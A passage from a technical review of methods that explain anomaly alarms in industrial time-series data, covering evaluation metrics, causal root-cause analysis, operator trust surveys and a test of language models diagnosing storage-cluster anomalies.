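All of these scores judge the alarm or the list of flagged channels. Mishra and colleagues proposed TemporalHM to judge how soon an explanation names an affected channel and how consistently it keeps doing so. Let $t_0$ be the onset, $T_a$ the length of the anomaly, and $t^*$ the first time at which any truly affected channel appears among the $k$ highest-ranked ones. Early identification $E$ and persistence $A$ are

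$$E=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{t^*-t_0}{T_a}\right),\qquad A=\frac{\text{number of steps with an affected channel in the top }k}{T_a},$$

and, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

$$\text{TemporalHM}_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,E\,A}{\beta^2E+A}.$$

Suppose a ten-minute attack tampers with one channel, which first enters the top ten after 30 seconds and spends 300 seconds there in total. Then $E$ is 0.95 and $A$ is 0.50, and with $\beta=1$ the score is 0.66. A $\beta$ above 1 gives more weight to persistence, although Mishra and colleagues describe it as giving priority to speed. With $\beta=2$ the score drops to 0.55, closer to the persistence of 0.50, and with $\beta=0.5$ it rises to 0.81.

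A larger weakness is that any single affected channel in the top $k$ counts as complete success. If an attack tampers with two channels and the second never ranks in the top $k$, the score is no lower. This also makes it easy to score well by chance. If SWaT's 51 channels were re-ranked at random every second during a 400-second attack, a single tampered channel would be in the top ten about 20% of the time and would first appear there after about four seconds, so $E$ would be 0.99 and TemporalHM about 0.33. With two tampered channels, TemporalHM would be about 0.53. A TemporalHM value is therefore hard to interpret without the score of a random ranking on the same attacks.

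The score also divides the delay by the anomaly's length, so a one-minute delay lowers $E$ by 0.5 in a two-minute attack but by only 0.03 in a half-hour attack, although the tank fills by the same amount during the delay in both.

The formula doesn't include the alarm, so an explanation can score well at times when no operator would have seen it. Mishra and colleagues also label each window by its first step. If they use those labels for $t^*$, the window that starts at the onset could get a perfect $E$ of 1, even though it isn't complete until 49 seconds later. This is the same window that improved LEMNA's rankings so much.

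### Explaining an anomaly before it happens

JAPE, a method from August 2026, predicts anomalies and names variables to explain them. The question of timing is harder for a prediction, because the operator reads the explanation before there is an abnormal event to compare it with.

A deletion test could still check whether the model relied on the named channels, but only later data can show whether those are the channels that will behave abnormally. This second check needs labels that give each affected channel its own start time, as the European Space Agency's dataset does. It also needs a time limit fixed in advance, since almost any channel will eventually do something unusual.

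It would also have to include a simple baseline. In one of the two missions in the spacecraft benchmark, the same group of 11 channels is involved in 97% of the anomalies. A method that always named those 11 would usually include an affected channel without any information about the coming event.

Successful warnings are the hardest to verify. If an operator acts on one and no fault occurs, the action may have prevented the fault, or there may have been no fault to prevent. A simulator could distinguish these cases by running the same plant twice from the same state, with and without the intervention, but the operator of a real plant sees only one of those runs.

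## Causal evidence: what an attribution can and cannot say about why the event happened

In the two-channel example, an attacker falsified A's reading as 3 while B stayed at 2, so the fault was in A. The same readings could also come from a fault in B. A might really have risen to 3 at step 5, and B, which should have risen to 6 one step later, might have stayed at 2 because its equipment had jammed.

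The detector receives the same numbers in both histories, so the score at step 6 is 16 in both, and each method gives the same attribution in both. Integrated gradients with the normal reference values points to A, which is right only in the history where A's reading is false. Raw-error ranking points to B, which is right only in the history where B is stuck.

An attribution method calculates its result from a detector, some readings and some reference values. The same inputs give the same result, or the same distribution of results if the method samples at random. So no method that has only this detector and these readings can tell a false reading on A from a stuck B. An engineer who knows that B's equipment jams every month has good reason to suspect B, but that knowledge comes from outside the readings.

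Other evidence can separate the two histories:

| Evidence | A's reading is false | B is stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Readings, score and attributions | Same | Same |
| A second gauge on A | Reads 1 | Reads 3 |
| Intervention: change the real A to 2 | B rises to 4 | B stays at 2 |
| Another channel that depends on the real A | Normal | Shifts |
| Logs | Altered network traffic | A repair record for B's equipment |

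A causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, helps with the fourth row. A graph with only the arrow from A to B wouldn't settle the question, because the real A drives B in both histories until the equipment jams. A larger graph would show which other channels should have moved if A had really risen.

*Robust Root Cause Diagnosis using In-Distribution Interventions* (2025) sets two conditions for a root cause. It must behave abnormally even while the variables that drive it are normal, and the anomaly would not have occurred if it had behaved normally. The replacement test from earlier sections resembles a check of the second condition, but it changes only the detector's input. Replacing A's readings with 1 brings the score to zero in both histories, but if B is stuck, the replacement does not free its jammed equipment.

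### Causes missing from the list of channels

A ranking of channels can't include a cause that no channel measures. Han, Absar and colleagues (2025), in *Root Cause Analysis of Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series*, give the example of an attacker who adds too much sodium hydroxide to the water, which changes its acidity and conductivity. If the plant doesn't log the dose, even the best ranking can trace the alarm only to the acidity and conductivity meters.

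A shared cause can also make one fault look like several. If a drop in voltage slows two pumps, both will look abnormal, and the one that reacts first may seem to have disturbed the other. In *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers*, Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues (2022) applied their method to four extreme flows at a river station in England, just below the point where three rivers meet. The method attributed the peak of 16 March 2019 almost entirely to the flows at three stations upstream. This is a sensible account of where the water came from, but the candidate causes did not include the weather, which affected all three rivers. Budhathoki and colleagues explicitly assume that the measured variables include the root causes.

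The channel that deviates most may be a symptom of the event, not its cause. *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019) shows this with two variables linked by $Y=X+N$, where $X$ and the noise $N$ are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1. If $X$ is 2 above its average and $N$ is 1 above its average, then $Y$ is 3 above its average. That is 2.1 standard deviations for $Y$ and 2 for $X$, so the effect is slightly more extreme than its cause.

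The gap can be much larger if the relation is curved. With $Y=X^3$ and a normally distributed $X$, an $X$ that is 4 standard deviations from average produces a $Y$ that is more than 16 from its average. Yet the two values are equally rare, because each value of $X$ produces exactly one value of $Y$. Janzing and colleagues therefore measure how unusual a value is by the probability of one at least as extreme:

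$$S(x)=-\log P\{\tau(X)\ge\tau(x)\},$$

where $\tau$ is any measure of extremeness, such as the distance from the average. They prove that

$$P\{S(Y)\ge c+\Delta \mid S(X)\ge c\}\le e^{-\Delta}.$$

So if $X$ has a score of at least $c$, the chance that $Y$'s score is at least $c+3$ is no more than 5%. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* (Orchard, Okati and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to larger graphs, proving that weak anomalies are unlikely to cause stronger ones if at most one path connects any two variables. This gives some support to starting with the highest-scoring channel, as long as the scores measure rarity in this way. But a small difference in scores is weak evidence, and the inequality holds whether $X$ causes $Y$ or $Y$ causes $X$, so it can't show the direction of influence.

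A false alarm has no event to explain, but an attribution method will still divide the anomaly score among the channels. An operator who reads the result as a diagnosis will look for a fault that doesn't exist.

### Root causes on a known causal graph

Budhathoki and colleagues start from a causal graph and a set of equations, one for each variable:

$$X_j=f_j(\mathrm{PA}_j,N_j).$$

$\mathrm{PA}_j$ denotes the parents of $X_j$, the variables with arrows into it, and $N_j$ is noise that represents everything else affecting $X_j$. The method assumes that the graph and equations are known, that the noise terms are independent, and that each noise value can be calculated from the observed readings. It then tests whether the target would still have been so extreme if the noise at some variable had been ordinary.

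Let $P_I$ be the probability that the target is at least as extreme as observed when the method draws new, normal noise for the variables in a set $I$ and keeps the observed noise for the rest. The contribution of variable $j$ is

$$C(j\mid I)=\log\frac{P_I}{P_{I\cup\{j\}}},$$

averaged over all orders in which the variables can enter $I$. This average is a Shapley value, and the contributions add up to the target's outlier score. For the example with $X=2$, $N=1$ and $Y=3$, the probabilities are:

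| New noise for | Probability that $Y$ is 3 or more |
|---|---|
| Neither variable | 1 |
| $X$ | 0.023 |
| $Y$ | 0.159 |
| Both | 0.017 |

The outlier score of $Y$ is $-\log 0.017$, or about 4.1. Averaging the contributions to this score over the two orders gives 3.0 for $X$ and 1.1 for $Y$'s own noise. The method therefore assigns 74% of the anomaly to $X$, even though $Y$'s value is more extreme.

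The method uses the same arithmetic as the Shapley attributions in earlier sections, but it replaces noise terms instead of readings. Changing the noise at $X$ also changes everything downstream of $X$, as it would in the real system, while replacing a reading in a detector's window leaves the other readings unchanged. *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (2026) describes a version that uses integrated gradients.

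Budhathoki and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 random graphs with linear equations. In each of 10,000 test cases, they gave one to five variables abnormal noise, and the method ranked these variables more accurately than sorting by distance from the average did. Deleting 10%, 20% or 40% of the graph's arrows lowered the method's accuracy, but not below that of the simpler ranking. They caution against generalising from these results, because the method may fail if the equations have the wrong form. The abnormal noise was also exactly the kind of fault that the method assumes.

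A stuck channel is a different kind of fault because the link from A to B has stopped working. In these equations it would appear as very unusual noise at B, which would identify the right equipment but not show that the link had failed. *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (2023) adds separate noise terms for the links, so a broken link can receive its own contribution.

Other methods use the order in which channels become abnormal. *Root Cause Identification for Collective Anomalies in Time Series* shows that some root causes can be identified directly from the graph and the time each anomaly appeared. This requires readings from the onset, because an alarm may sound only after the disturbance has spread. In *On the Fly Detection of Root Causes from Observed Data* (2024), a channel is anomalous when it crosses a threshold, and every root cause must be anomalous. That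 definition rules out B as a root cause in the second history, because 2 is an ordinary reading for B.

Industrial plants have feedback loops because controllers act on what they measure. In SWaT, for example, the tank level and the pump affect each other. *Causal explanations of outliers in systems with lagged time-dependencies* (2026), which adapts Budhathoki and colleagues' method to delayed effects, notes that anomalies in such systems seldom have a single cause. In *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs*, Schkoda and Janzing (2026) prove that their method can produce a shortlist of candidates when the disturbance is strong enough and spreads by the same linear equations as in normal operation. The shortlist contains the true root causes and any of their parents that lie on a loop with them. If the loop consisted of only the tank level and the pump, the shortlist would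 contain both, whichever one had failed.

### Treating a fault as an intervention: RCD and CIRCA

In causal analysis, an intervention is an outside change to how a variable gets its value. If a fault is an intervention on one channel, that channel's relation to its parents should change, while channels downstream should still respond to their own parents as usual.

CIRCA tests for this change directly. According to *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference* (2024), it builds a causal graph from knowledge of the system and uses regression to test which variables no longer match the values predicted from their parents in the graph. In the two-channel plant, with an arrow from A to B, such a test would flag B in both histories, because B is 2 when the value predicted from A's reading of 3 is 6.

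*Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Microservices through Causal Discovery* (Ikram, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2022) introduces RCD, a method that doesn't need a complete graph. It is designed for cloud software made up of many small programs, called microservices. RCD compares data from before and after the failure, using statistical tests to see which variables remain related once others are taken into account. It divides the variables into groups so that it learns only the part of the graph around the root cause.

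Both methods need data from after the failure, but little may be available when an alarm sounds. Orchard and colleagues point out that real applications often provide only a few samples, or just one. Lee, Zhou and Kocaoglu try to reduce this need by learning a partial graph before anything fails (*Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Microservices via Bayesian Root Cause Discovery*).

*Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026) compared 15 methods with random selection. RCD and CIRCA were among the five that generally did best, but all the causal methods had difficulty with large systems. CIRCA's results depended on the stated failure time, especially in a large system, while RCD was less sensitive to it. An error in the estimated onset can therefore mislead a causal method too, because it mixes normal and abnormal data in the two periods the method compares.

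### AERCA: learning the relations and looking for shocks

Han and colleagues' method, AERCA, learns the relations between channels from normal data. It uses Granger causality, under which one channel "causes" another if its past readings improve predictions of the other. A channel can meet this definition without affecting the other. For example, if an unmeasured valve changes a flow after one second and a pressure after two, the flow will help predict the pressure.

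AERCA models the readings of all channels at time $t$ as

$$x_t=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\omega_k(x_{t-k})\,x_{t-k}+u_t .$$

Each $\omega_k$ is a neural network that outputs a table of coefficients, which show how strongly each channel influences every other after $k$ steps. The remainder $u_t$ represents external shocks, meaning whatever the past readings don't explain. The method works as follows:

1. An encoder predicts each reading from the past and subtracts the prediction to obtain the shocks.
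2. A decoder rebuilds the current readings from recent shocks and older readings.
3. Training on normal data favours sparse coefficients and pushes the shocks towards independent normal distributions.
4. When new data arrive, AERCA divides each shock's distance from its normal average by its usual spread. The channels and time steps with unusually large values are the candidate root causes.

With the true equations of the two-channel plant, the shocks would be 2 for A at step 5 and −4 for B at step 6. If B is stuck, these shocks describe events well, because A changed and then B failed to respond. If A's reading is false, the shock at B is spurious. The shocks are also the prediction errors that the original detector squares to get its score. AERCA's root-cause score is therefore a rescaled raw error, and its advantage must come from how it trains the predictor.

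The method assumes that no hidden variable affects several channels and that no channel affects another within a single time step. Han and colleagues also warn that not every attack is a shock of this kind. Their results for the top three channels, averaged over five runs, were:

| Data | Channels | AERCA | RCD | CIRCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear equations | 4 | 1.000 | 0.817 | 0.800 |
| Nonlinear equations | 6 | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.717 |
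| Simulated predators and prey | 40 | 1.000 | 0.133 | 0.107 |
| Lorenz 96 (simulated) | 20 | 0.996 | 0.333 | 0.330 |
| SWaT | 51 | 0.290 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| MSDS | 10 | 0.908 | 0.573 | 0.860 |

The measure is top-k recall, except that it divides by k when more than k channels are affected. AERCA was nearly perfect on the simulated data, where Han and colleagues inserted the anomalies as the kind of shocks it is designed to detect. On SWaT, it ranked a correct channel first in 22% of cases and scored 0.455 for the top ten channels. When it also had to identify the right time step, its top-ranked result was correct only 2% of the time.

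Han and colleagues think the results on SWaT are worse because the plant violates AERCA's assumptions. Their data preparation may also have contributed. They kept one reading every ten seconds, so if a pump responds to the tank level within a few seconds, the two changes can appear simultaneous.

It is also unclear how far these results are above chance. The paper lists an average of 13.35 affected variables for each of the 20 SWaT test sequences, although most of the attacks targeted a single point. If about 13 of the 51 channels counted as correct, a random ranking would score about 0.26 for the top three, close to AERCA's 0.290. More likely, the average counts a channel again at every time step it is affected. With one correct channel, a random ranking would score 0.06, well below AERCA.

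### OracleAD's claim to find root causes

Cho, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Temporal Causality for Interpretable Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, claim that their detector, OracleAD, directly pinpoints root-cause variables. OracleAD summarises each channel's recent history as a list of numbers, which they call a causal embedding. It then updates each channel's summary using the others and measures the distance between each pair. The average distances during training form a template of normal relations. When an anomaly occurs, OracleAD adds up how far each channel's distances have moved from the template and ranks the channels by the total.

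"Causal" here means that the model uses the past to predict the present. OracleAD has no causal graph and doesn't estimate what an intervention would do. The distance between two channels is the same in both directions, so a disturbed relation counts equally against both. In the two-channel plant, A and B would always tie. With more channels, the one with the most disturbed relations ranks first. That channel may be the source of a fault, or it may show a symptom and be connected to many other channels.

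The numerical test of this ranking covers eight time points from SMD, the dataset of computer servers. OracleAD ranked a correct channel first every time, and its top three included 19 of the 21 correct channels. The other two came from events with four correct channels each, which could not all fit in a top three. This is a good result, but SMD has 327 anomalies. Cho and colleagues chose these eight time points as representative and tested no other method on them. As described earlier, a baseline with no model put an affected channel in its top three for 96% of SMD events.

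The test therefore shows that OracleAD can identify abnormal channels in selected cases, but not that those channels caused the events, because nobody intervened on them or compared the ranking with a known causal chain. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that a single template of normal relations may not suit SWaT, which has separate subsystems and both continuous and on/off channels. They also note that the totals can stay high while a system recovers, which may cause false alarms.

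### Causal methods on SWaT, and the danger of a wrong graph

In Mishra and colleagues' comparison on SWaT, the causal methods did not beat the best attribution methods. AERCA had a top-3 recall of 0.290, compared with 0.393 for ShaTS and 0.537 for conditional attribution, and RCD and CIRCA scored zero. On MSDS, AERCA came close to both attribution methods.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. The figures for the causal methods match those in Han and colleagues' paper to three decimal places, so they were probably taken from it and not from new runs. If so, they may come from different test cases than the attribution methods' results, and the two papers also calculate recall slightly differently. In Han and colleagues' results, RCD and CIRCA have identical SWaT scores at every k, including the variation between runs. Two different algorithms are unlikely to match this closely by chance,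 which suggests that neither was working properly on these data.

SWaT is also a poor test of whether causal methods find causes, because a method can score well by finding the tampered channel without explaining how the disturbance spread.

Still, the poor results are plausible, because a causal method depends on its graph. In the example $Y=X+N$, a reversed arrow can mislead badly by moving the larger deviation from $X$ to $Y$. With the correct arrow from $X$ to $Y$, $X$ is 2 standard deviations from its expected value, while $Y$ is only 1 standard deviation from its expected value given $X$. If the arrow instead runs from $Y$ to $X$, $Y$ has no parents and is 2.1 standard deviations from its expected value of 0. Given that $Y$ is 3, the expected value of $X$ is 1.5, so the observed value of 2 is only 0.7 standard deviations away.

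| Graph | How unexpected is $X$? | How unexpected is $Y$? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| $X\to Y$ (correct) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| $Y\to X$ (reversed) | 0.7 | 2.1 |

Without a graph, the two variables nearly tie, and an engineer would probably check both. With the reversed graph, the wrong variable clearly ranks first. If both variables are normally distributed, data from normal operation can't reveal the mistake, because the two graphs fit it equally well. Budhathoki and colleagues tested the effect of deleting arrows, but not of reversing them.

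It is easy to draw the arrows in a causal graph backwards. Budhathoki and colleagues describe a shop's website that calls a database. A diagram of the software has an arrow from the website to the database, but a causal graph of delays needs the opposite arrow, because a slow database makes the website wait. A graph of workload would keep the original arrow, since more visitors to the website mean more requests to the database.

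In a water plant, a causal graph of sensor readings can be wrong because a reading can differ from the quantity it measures. The controller responds to the tank level reading, but the water responds to the real level. The two match in normal operation, so a method that learns its graph from recordings of normal operation can't tell them apart. When the reading is false, the graph predicts the wrong response for any channel that depends on the real level.

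## Surveys and case reports: whether explanations earn operators' trust

An operator usually has to act on an alarm, or ignore it, before anyone knows what caused it. Trust in alarms is warranted when operators rely on them as much as they deserve, acting on the real ones and dismissing the false ones. More trust is not always better. Suppose a detector raises 100 alarms, 40 of them real, and operators respond in one of three ways (the numbers are invented):

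| | Real alarms acted on | False alarms acted on | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 30 of 40 | 30 of 60 | 60 |
| Explanation that makes every alarm more convincing | 36 of 40 | 45 of 60 | 51 |
| Explanation that helps expose false alarms | 36 of 40 | 12 of 60 | 84 |

Operators find the same number of real faults with both explanations, but with the merely convincing one they also act on 45 false alarms instead of 12. That explanation might still score higher in a survey about trust, because operators act on 81 alarms with it and only 48 with the other.

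An explanation can help operators recognize a false alarm if they know something about the channel it points to. If most of the anomaly score comes from a flow meter that a technician is recalibrating that morning, the water is probably fine. For a real alarm, a short list of channels gives the technician a place to start looking.

But an explanation can help expose false alarms only if it differs between false and real ones, which isn't guaranteed. On the SKAB benchmark, the replacement method of Srinivasan and colleagues worked equally often for both, so its success gave an operator no reason to believe an alarm.

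A wrong explanation can also discredit a correct alarm. In the two-channel example, a technician who inspects B will find it working properly and may report a false alarm, even though A's reading is still false. The controlled tests suggest this could happen often, since even the best detector's raw errors ranked the wrong channel first for 61% of the manipulations it detected.

### A survey of seven industrial operators

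Fung and colleagues surveyed seven people who work with industrial control systems, in fields ranging from electricity transmission to unmanned vehicles. They recruited participants with email flyers and LinkedIn messages, partly by searching for security job titles. Most of the seven had security or engineering roles, and one supervised operators. All had experience with rule-based anomaly detection, and four had used machine-learning detectors.

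The participants saw a sample output for a simulated attack on SWaT, with a current value, an anomaly score and an alert level for each channel. They then rated how useful the detector would be if it listed only the top 2, 5, 10 or 20 of 34 channels, or all of them. (The survey used an earlier version of the data with fewer channels.) For each shorter list, the survey gave three possible error rates, meaning the share of attacks for which the manipulated channel is missing from the list. These are the average ratings, from 1 for "not at all useful" to 5 for "extremely useful", with the error rates in brackets:

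| Channels listed | High error | Medium error | Low error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |

The full list of 34 channels, which always includes the right one, got 2.43. That is better than any of the high-error lists, so the participants preferred no selection to a bad one. This makes sense for the 20-channel list in particular, because missing the manipulated channel 30% of the time is not much better than picking 20 of the 34 channels at random, which would miss it 41% of the time.

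Fung and colleagues say that, for one of their detectors on SWaT, the high error rates roughly match raw-error ranking at the first alarm, and the medium ones roughly match their best ensemble. They conclude that operators would probably find the ensemble moderately useful. That is a generous reading, because "moderately useful" is a 3 on the scale and only the 20-channel list reached it. All the ratings above 4 were for error rates that the ensemble didn't achieve.

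An error rate of 10% scored differently depending on the length of the list, averaging 4.14 with five channels and 3.14 with twenty. Operators may value a shorter list because it leaves less to check. Each question also presented three error rates together, and 10% was the lowest for five channels but the middle one for twenty. Some participants may have ranked the options within each question, which would make the averages a weaker measure of how useful a given list would be. With seven participants, changing one person's answer by a point moves an average by 0.14.

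The written answers are in some ways more informative than the ratings. Three participants complained that false alarms led to "wild goose chases". Two said that alerts came with too little data and context to trace a problem to its source. Several thought attributions could help in their work, for example to choose which tests to run next or to combine with control-system logs. Participants disagreed about how much an explanation should include. Two generally wanted more information, while another wanted less because every wrong attribution takes effort to investigate. A fourth preferred a list of up to ten sensors with few errors to a shorter list with more errors. Two others doubted that operators would trust a model with a high error rate.

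The survey gave participants the error rates, which is a bigger limitation than its sample size. Operators of a real plant don't know how often their own detector's lists are wrong, and if the plant is attacked once in ten years, they can't easily find out. They could use a figure from a test on SWaT, but even in that test accuracy differed a lot between attacks and between types of channel.

The participants also knew that the alarm came from an attack, and the stated error rates covered only attacks. If nine out of ten alarms are false and the list includes the manipulated channel for 80% of the real ones, only 8 alarms in 100 come with a list that includes a manipulated channel. The survey therefore provides some evidence about how operators would use a list once they believe an alarm, but none about whether the list would help them decide to believe it.

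### A dashboard for power-plant operators

Interviews with operators of a German coal-fired power plant come closer to everyday work. Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, in *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, describe a dashboard that explains the alarms of an autoencoder trained on the plant's data. For each alarm, the operator can see:

- similar anomalies from the past
- a ring chart of how much each signal contributed
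- the actual course of a signal next to its expected course
- messages from the plant's ordinary alarm log at the same time.

In September 2023, the team presented the dashboard to operators at a training centre and then interviewed five of them separately for about 15 minutes each. The five had between a few months and 40 years of experience, and they rated each part of the dashboard from 0 to 4. The ring chart did best. All five gave it the highest rating because it would help them decide where to send a colleague. Most also gave the highest rating to the comparison of actual and expected signals, which their existing screens don't offer directly.

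The ring chart adds up each signal's reconstruction errors over the period of the anomaly, so it is a form of raw-error ranking, which often put the wrong channel first in controlled tests. The interviews covered how helpful operators found the chart, not how often it was right. Operators could reasonably like a chart that points to one signal even if they had no way to tell whether it was the correct one.

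The comparison of signals has a similar weakness. Its "expected" line is the autoencoder's reconstruction, and a fault in one channel can distort the reconstruction of a healthy one. The operator would then see the healthy signal deviate from an incorrect expected line.

Displaying similar anomalies is more promising, because it can lead the operator to evidence that isn't in the sensor readings. Dix and colleagues give the example of an alarm that resembles one from two weeks earlier, which an inspection traced to a clogged roller mill, so the operator has a specific fault to check for. But the dashboard finds similar anomalies by comparing patterns of reconstruction error, so different faults with the same pattern would look alike. The team says this part needs more analysis.

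All five operators found the dashboard very helpful and agreed that such a system should only raise alarms and never intervene by itself. One field operator pointed out that somebody standing next to an engine can hear that it is running badly, but nobody can hear this from the control room. Staff would also discover wrong explanations through on-site inspections like this.

The operators' praise is weak evidence that the dashboard improves decisions. They gave it during a training day, not while handling alarms on a shift, and the people questioning them had built the dashboard and had just presented it.

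### Buildings, a blast furnace and satellites

Idé and Abe tried their method, likelihood compensation, on predictions of a building's energy use. It finds the input corrections that would make an observed value likely, and it only needs to run the prediction model. This suits building owners, who may know little about the model or its training data when several vendors supply parts of the monitoring system. Idé and Abe report that expert feedback confirmed the method's usefulness in practice.

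Explanations expressed as corrections in the units of the inputs suit expert review. For example, an expert can judge whether a building plausibly used energy as if the outside air had been five degrees colder. But a plausible explanation can be wrong, and an expert with no independent record of what happened may still accept it.

The blast-furnace experts had more to compare the explanations with, because Mishra and colleagues used process logs and historical anomalies that experts had annotated. They report that process engineers confirmed the correct groups of sensors in "nearly all" of the anomalies evaluated. They don't give the number, and the data are confidential, so nobody else can repeat the check. Finding the right group is also easier than finding the right sensor. On SWaT, the same method's top three channels included none of the tampered ones for 14 of 36 attacks.

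The team also added six kinds of fault, such as spikes, slow drifts and lost signals, to recorded data from individual furnace sensors. The method consistently found the altered sensors. In these tests the team knew which sensor was faulty, but because they edited recorded data, the disturbance did not spread to other sensors as it would in a real fault.

*The Making of the European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2025) sets out nine requirements that spacecraft operations engineers and machine-learning specialists drew up together. One, described earlier, is a list of the affected channels. A mission can have thousands of channels, so the engineers expected the list to save a lot of work and make the algorithm more trustworthy. False alarms, their main complaint, reduce trust.

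A list of channels may not solve that problem. Many planned manoeuvres and other routine events look like anomalies in the telemetry, and Kotowski and colleagues found that distinguishing them from real anomalies can take expert knowledge and information from outside the dataset. If a detector raises an alarm during a planned manoeuvre and correctly lists the channels that the manoeuvre disturbed, the list makes a false alarm look more serious. In that case, the mission schedule would help the engineer more than a better attribution method.

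The engineers' own judgement was also imperfect. They were surprised when algorithms found genuine anomalies that their reports had missed, and they realised that they sometimes couldn't decide whether an event was an anomaly. An expert's approval of an explanation is therefore useful but not conclusive evidence.

*Towards Explainable and Secure AI for Space Mission Operations* (Kotowski, Wilczyński and colleagues, 2025) describes a service, built in a related project at the agency, that explains alarms on request. It uses LIME to rank telemetry channels and CoMTE to show what a normal signal would have looked like. Users helped shape its reports in workshops, and it can give managers a short summary and engineers more detail. The developers tried it with one detector on CATS, a public benchmark, and operations engineers reviewed the results. This was a demonstration, not use during a mission,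 and the service is meant to become part of a larger agency platform.

One stated purpose of the service is to build trust "by increasing user confidence in model predictions". The merely convincing explanation in the first table would also increase confidence. The same project's catalogue of security risks includes overreliance, which it treats as a risk to the user's decision, so its developers know that users can become too confident. Showing that the service avoids this would require a test that includes false alarms as well as correct ones.

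### Measuring decisions instead of opinions

The evidence so far consists of ratings, requests and expert reviews. None of it compares operators' decisions with and without explanations, so it can't show whether their trust is warranted.

Some studies of explanations test understanding separately from satisfaction. The questionnaire *Objective questions and satisfaction survey* asks readers factual questions about explanations of a time-series prediction, such as which feature seems most important at the current moment. It then asks them to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agree that they understood the explanations. Asking both helps because people can think they understand a chart but misread it. However, a reader could answer every factual question correctly even if the explanation points to the wrong sensor.

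In a direct test, operators would respond to a mix of real and false alarms on a plant simulator. Some would see only the alarm and the usual trend displays, and others would also see an explanation. The explanations would have to be wrong as often as the method is in practice, because hand-picked correct ones would miss the main danger. The researchers would record which alarms operators acted on, which instrument they checked first, and how long they took to find the fault.

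The result could differ between tasks, because an explanation might shorten the search after a real alarm but make operators slower to dismiss a false one. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the plant, since a wasted inspection costs far less than an overflowing chemical tank. The training centre where Dix and colleagues held their interviews already has a power-plant simulator, so the experiment would not need new facilities.

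### Language models as interpreters

After their interviews, Dix and colleagues added written summaries to the dashboard at the operators' suggestion. Turning a few numbers into a sentence is fairly safe if the software copies them correctly. It is much harder for a language model to work out what happened from the raw data.

Stanzione and colleagues tested this in 2026 on SHAD, their benchmark of storage-cluster recordings with 171 channels. They used models from five families: Claude, Gemini, Llama, Mistral and Grok. Each model received one recording at a time and had to answer five questions in a single call: whether there was an anomaly, which channel it affected (one was enough), when it happened, what type it was and how severe. The recording came as a set of summary statistics for each channel, as an image with one small plot per channel, or as the model's own description of that image.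 The results below are averages over the three formats. The first three columns are F1 scores, with a best value of 1, and the last two are the percentage of correct answers:

| Model family | Anomaly present | Type | Severity | Names an affected channel | Locates the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.6% | 11.9% |
| Gemini | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| Llama | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.9% | 3.1% |
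| Mistral | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 1.8% | 3.1% |
| Grok | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 4.8% | 4.8% |

Most of the models almost always answered that there was an anomaly, so the moderate scores in the first column overstate their success. Of the 215 recordings, 132 contain an anomaly. A program that always said yes would score about 0.47, if the F1 is averaged over the two possible answers and weighted by how common each one is. Grok was the exception and judged most recordings to be normal, especially when given the summary statistics.

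Difficulty alone can't explain the low scores for naming a channel. In the 94 recordings with a server or storage-program fault, the labels mark an average of at least 47 of the 171 channels as affected for each type of fault. Naming a channel at random would therefore be right more than a quarter of the time in those recordings. The models did much worse, so something must have caused them to miss consistently. They may have picked channels that reacted across the whole cluster, which the labels don't count, or given names that didn't match the official ones. An operator still couldn't use their answers to find the targeted component, but the scores may understate how well the models recognise unusual behaviour.

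Stanzione and colleagues then told the models whether there was an anomaly, and accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points for naming a channel and 8 for locating the time. When they also supplied the affected components, accuracy in locating the time rose by about 14 points on average. If that gain is measured from the unaided results, average accuracy reached roughly 20%. The F1 score for the type of anomaly rose by about 0.05, and the score for severity hardly changed.

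These hints came from the benchmark's labels, so they were always correct. A real system would have to get them from a detector and an attribution method. On SHAD, the detectors' channel rankings were close to random, so the language model would often receive the wrong components and base its explanation on them.

The test used one call to each model, without tools or further training. Stanzione and colleagues present it as a simple baseline and suggest examining channels separately or reasoning in several stages. An agent that can run code could calculate which channels changed most, plot them one at a time and search the logs, but these results don't show how well it would do. Newer models may also do better on the original task.

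They do show why a well-written explanation needs checking. The prompt asked the models to give reasons for their answers, so a model that nearly always reports an anomaly will also give reasons for recordings in which nothing went wrong. Those reasons may mention real channels and fluctuations, because any 18-hour recording of a busy system contains some. An operator therefore can't judge whether a diagnosis is correct by how sensible it sounds.

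An explanation can name the right channel and still recommend the wrong action. In the SWaT attack on the feed tank, the level sensor read 1,100 mm while the real level was falling. From that reading, a language model might generate an explanation that the tank was overfilling and a recommendation to pump water out, which would have emptied the tank sooner. The operator could check the explanation by comparing the flow into the tank with the flow out. If more water is leaving than entering, the level can't be rising, and someone should look at the tank before changing the pumps.
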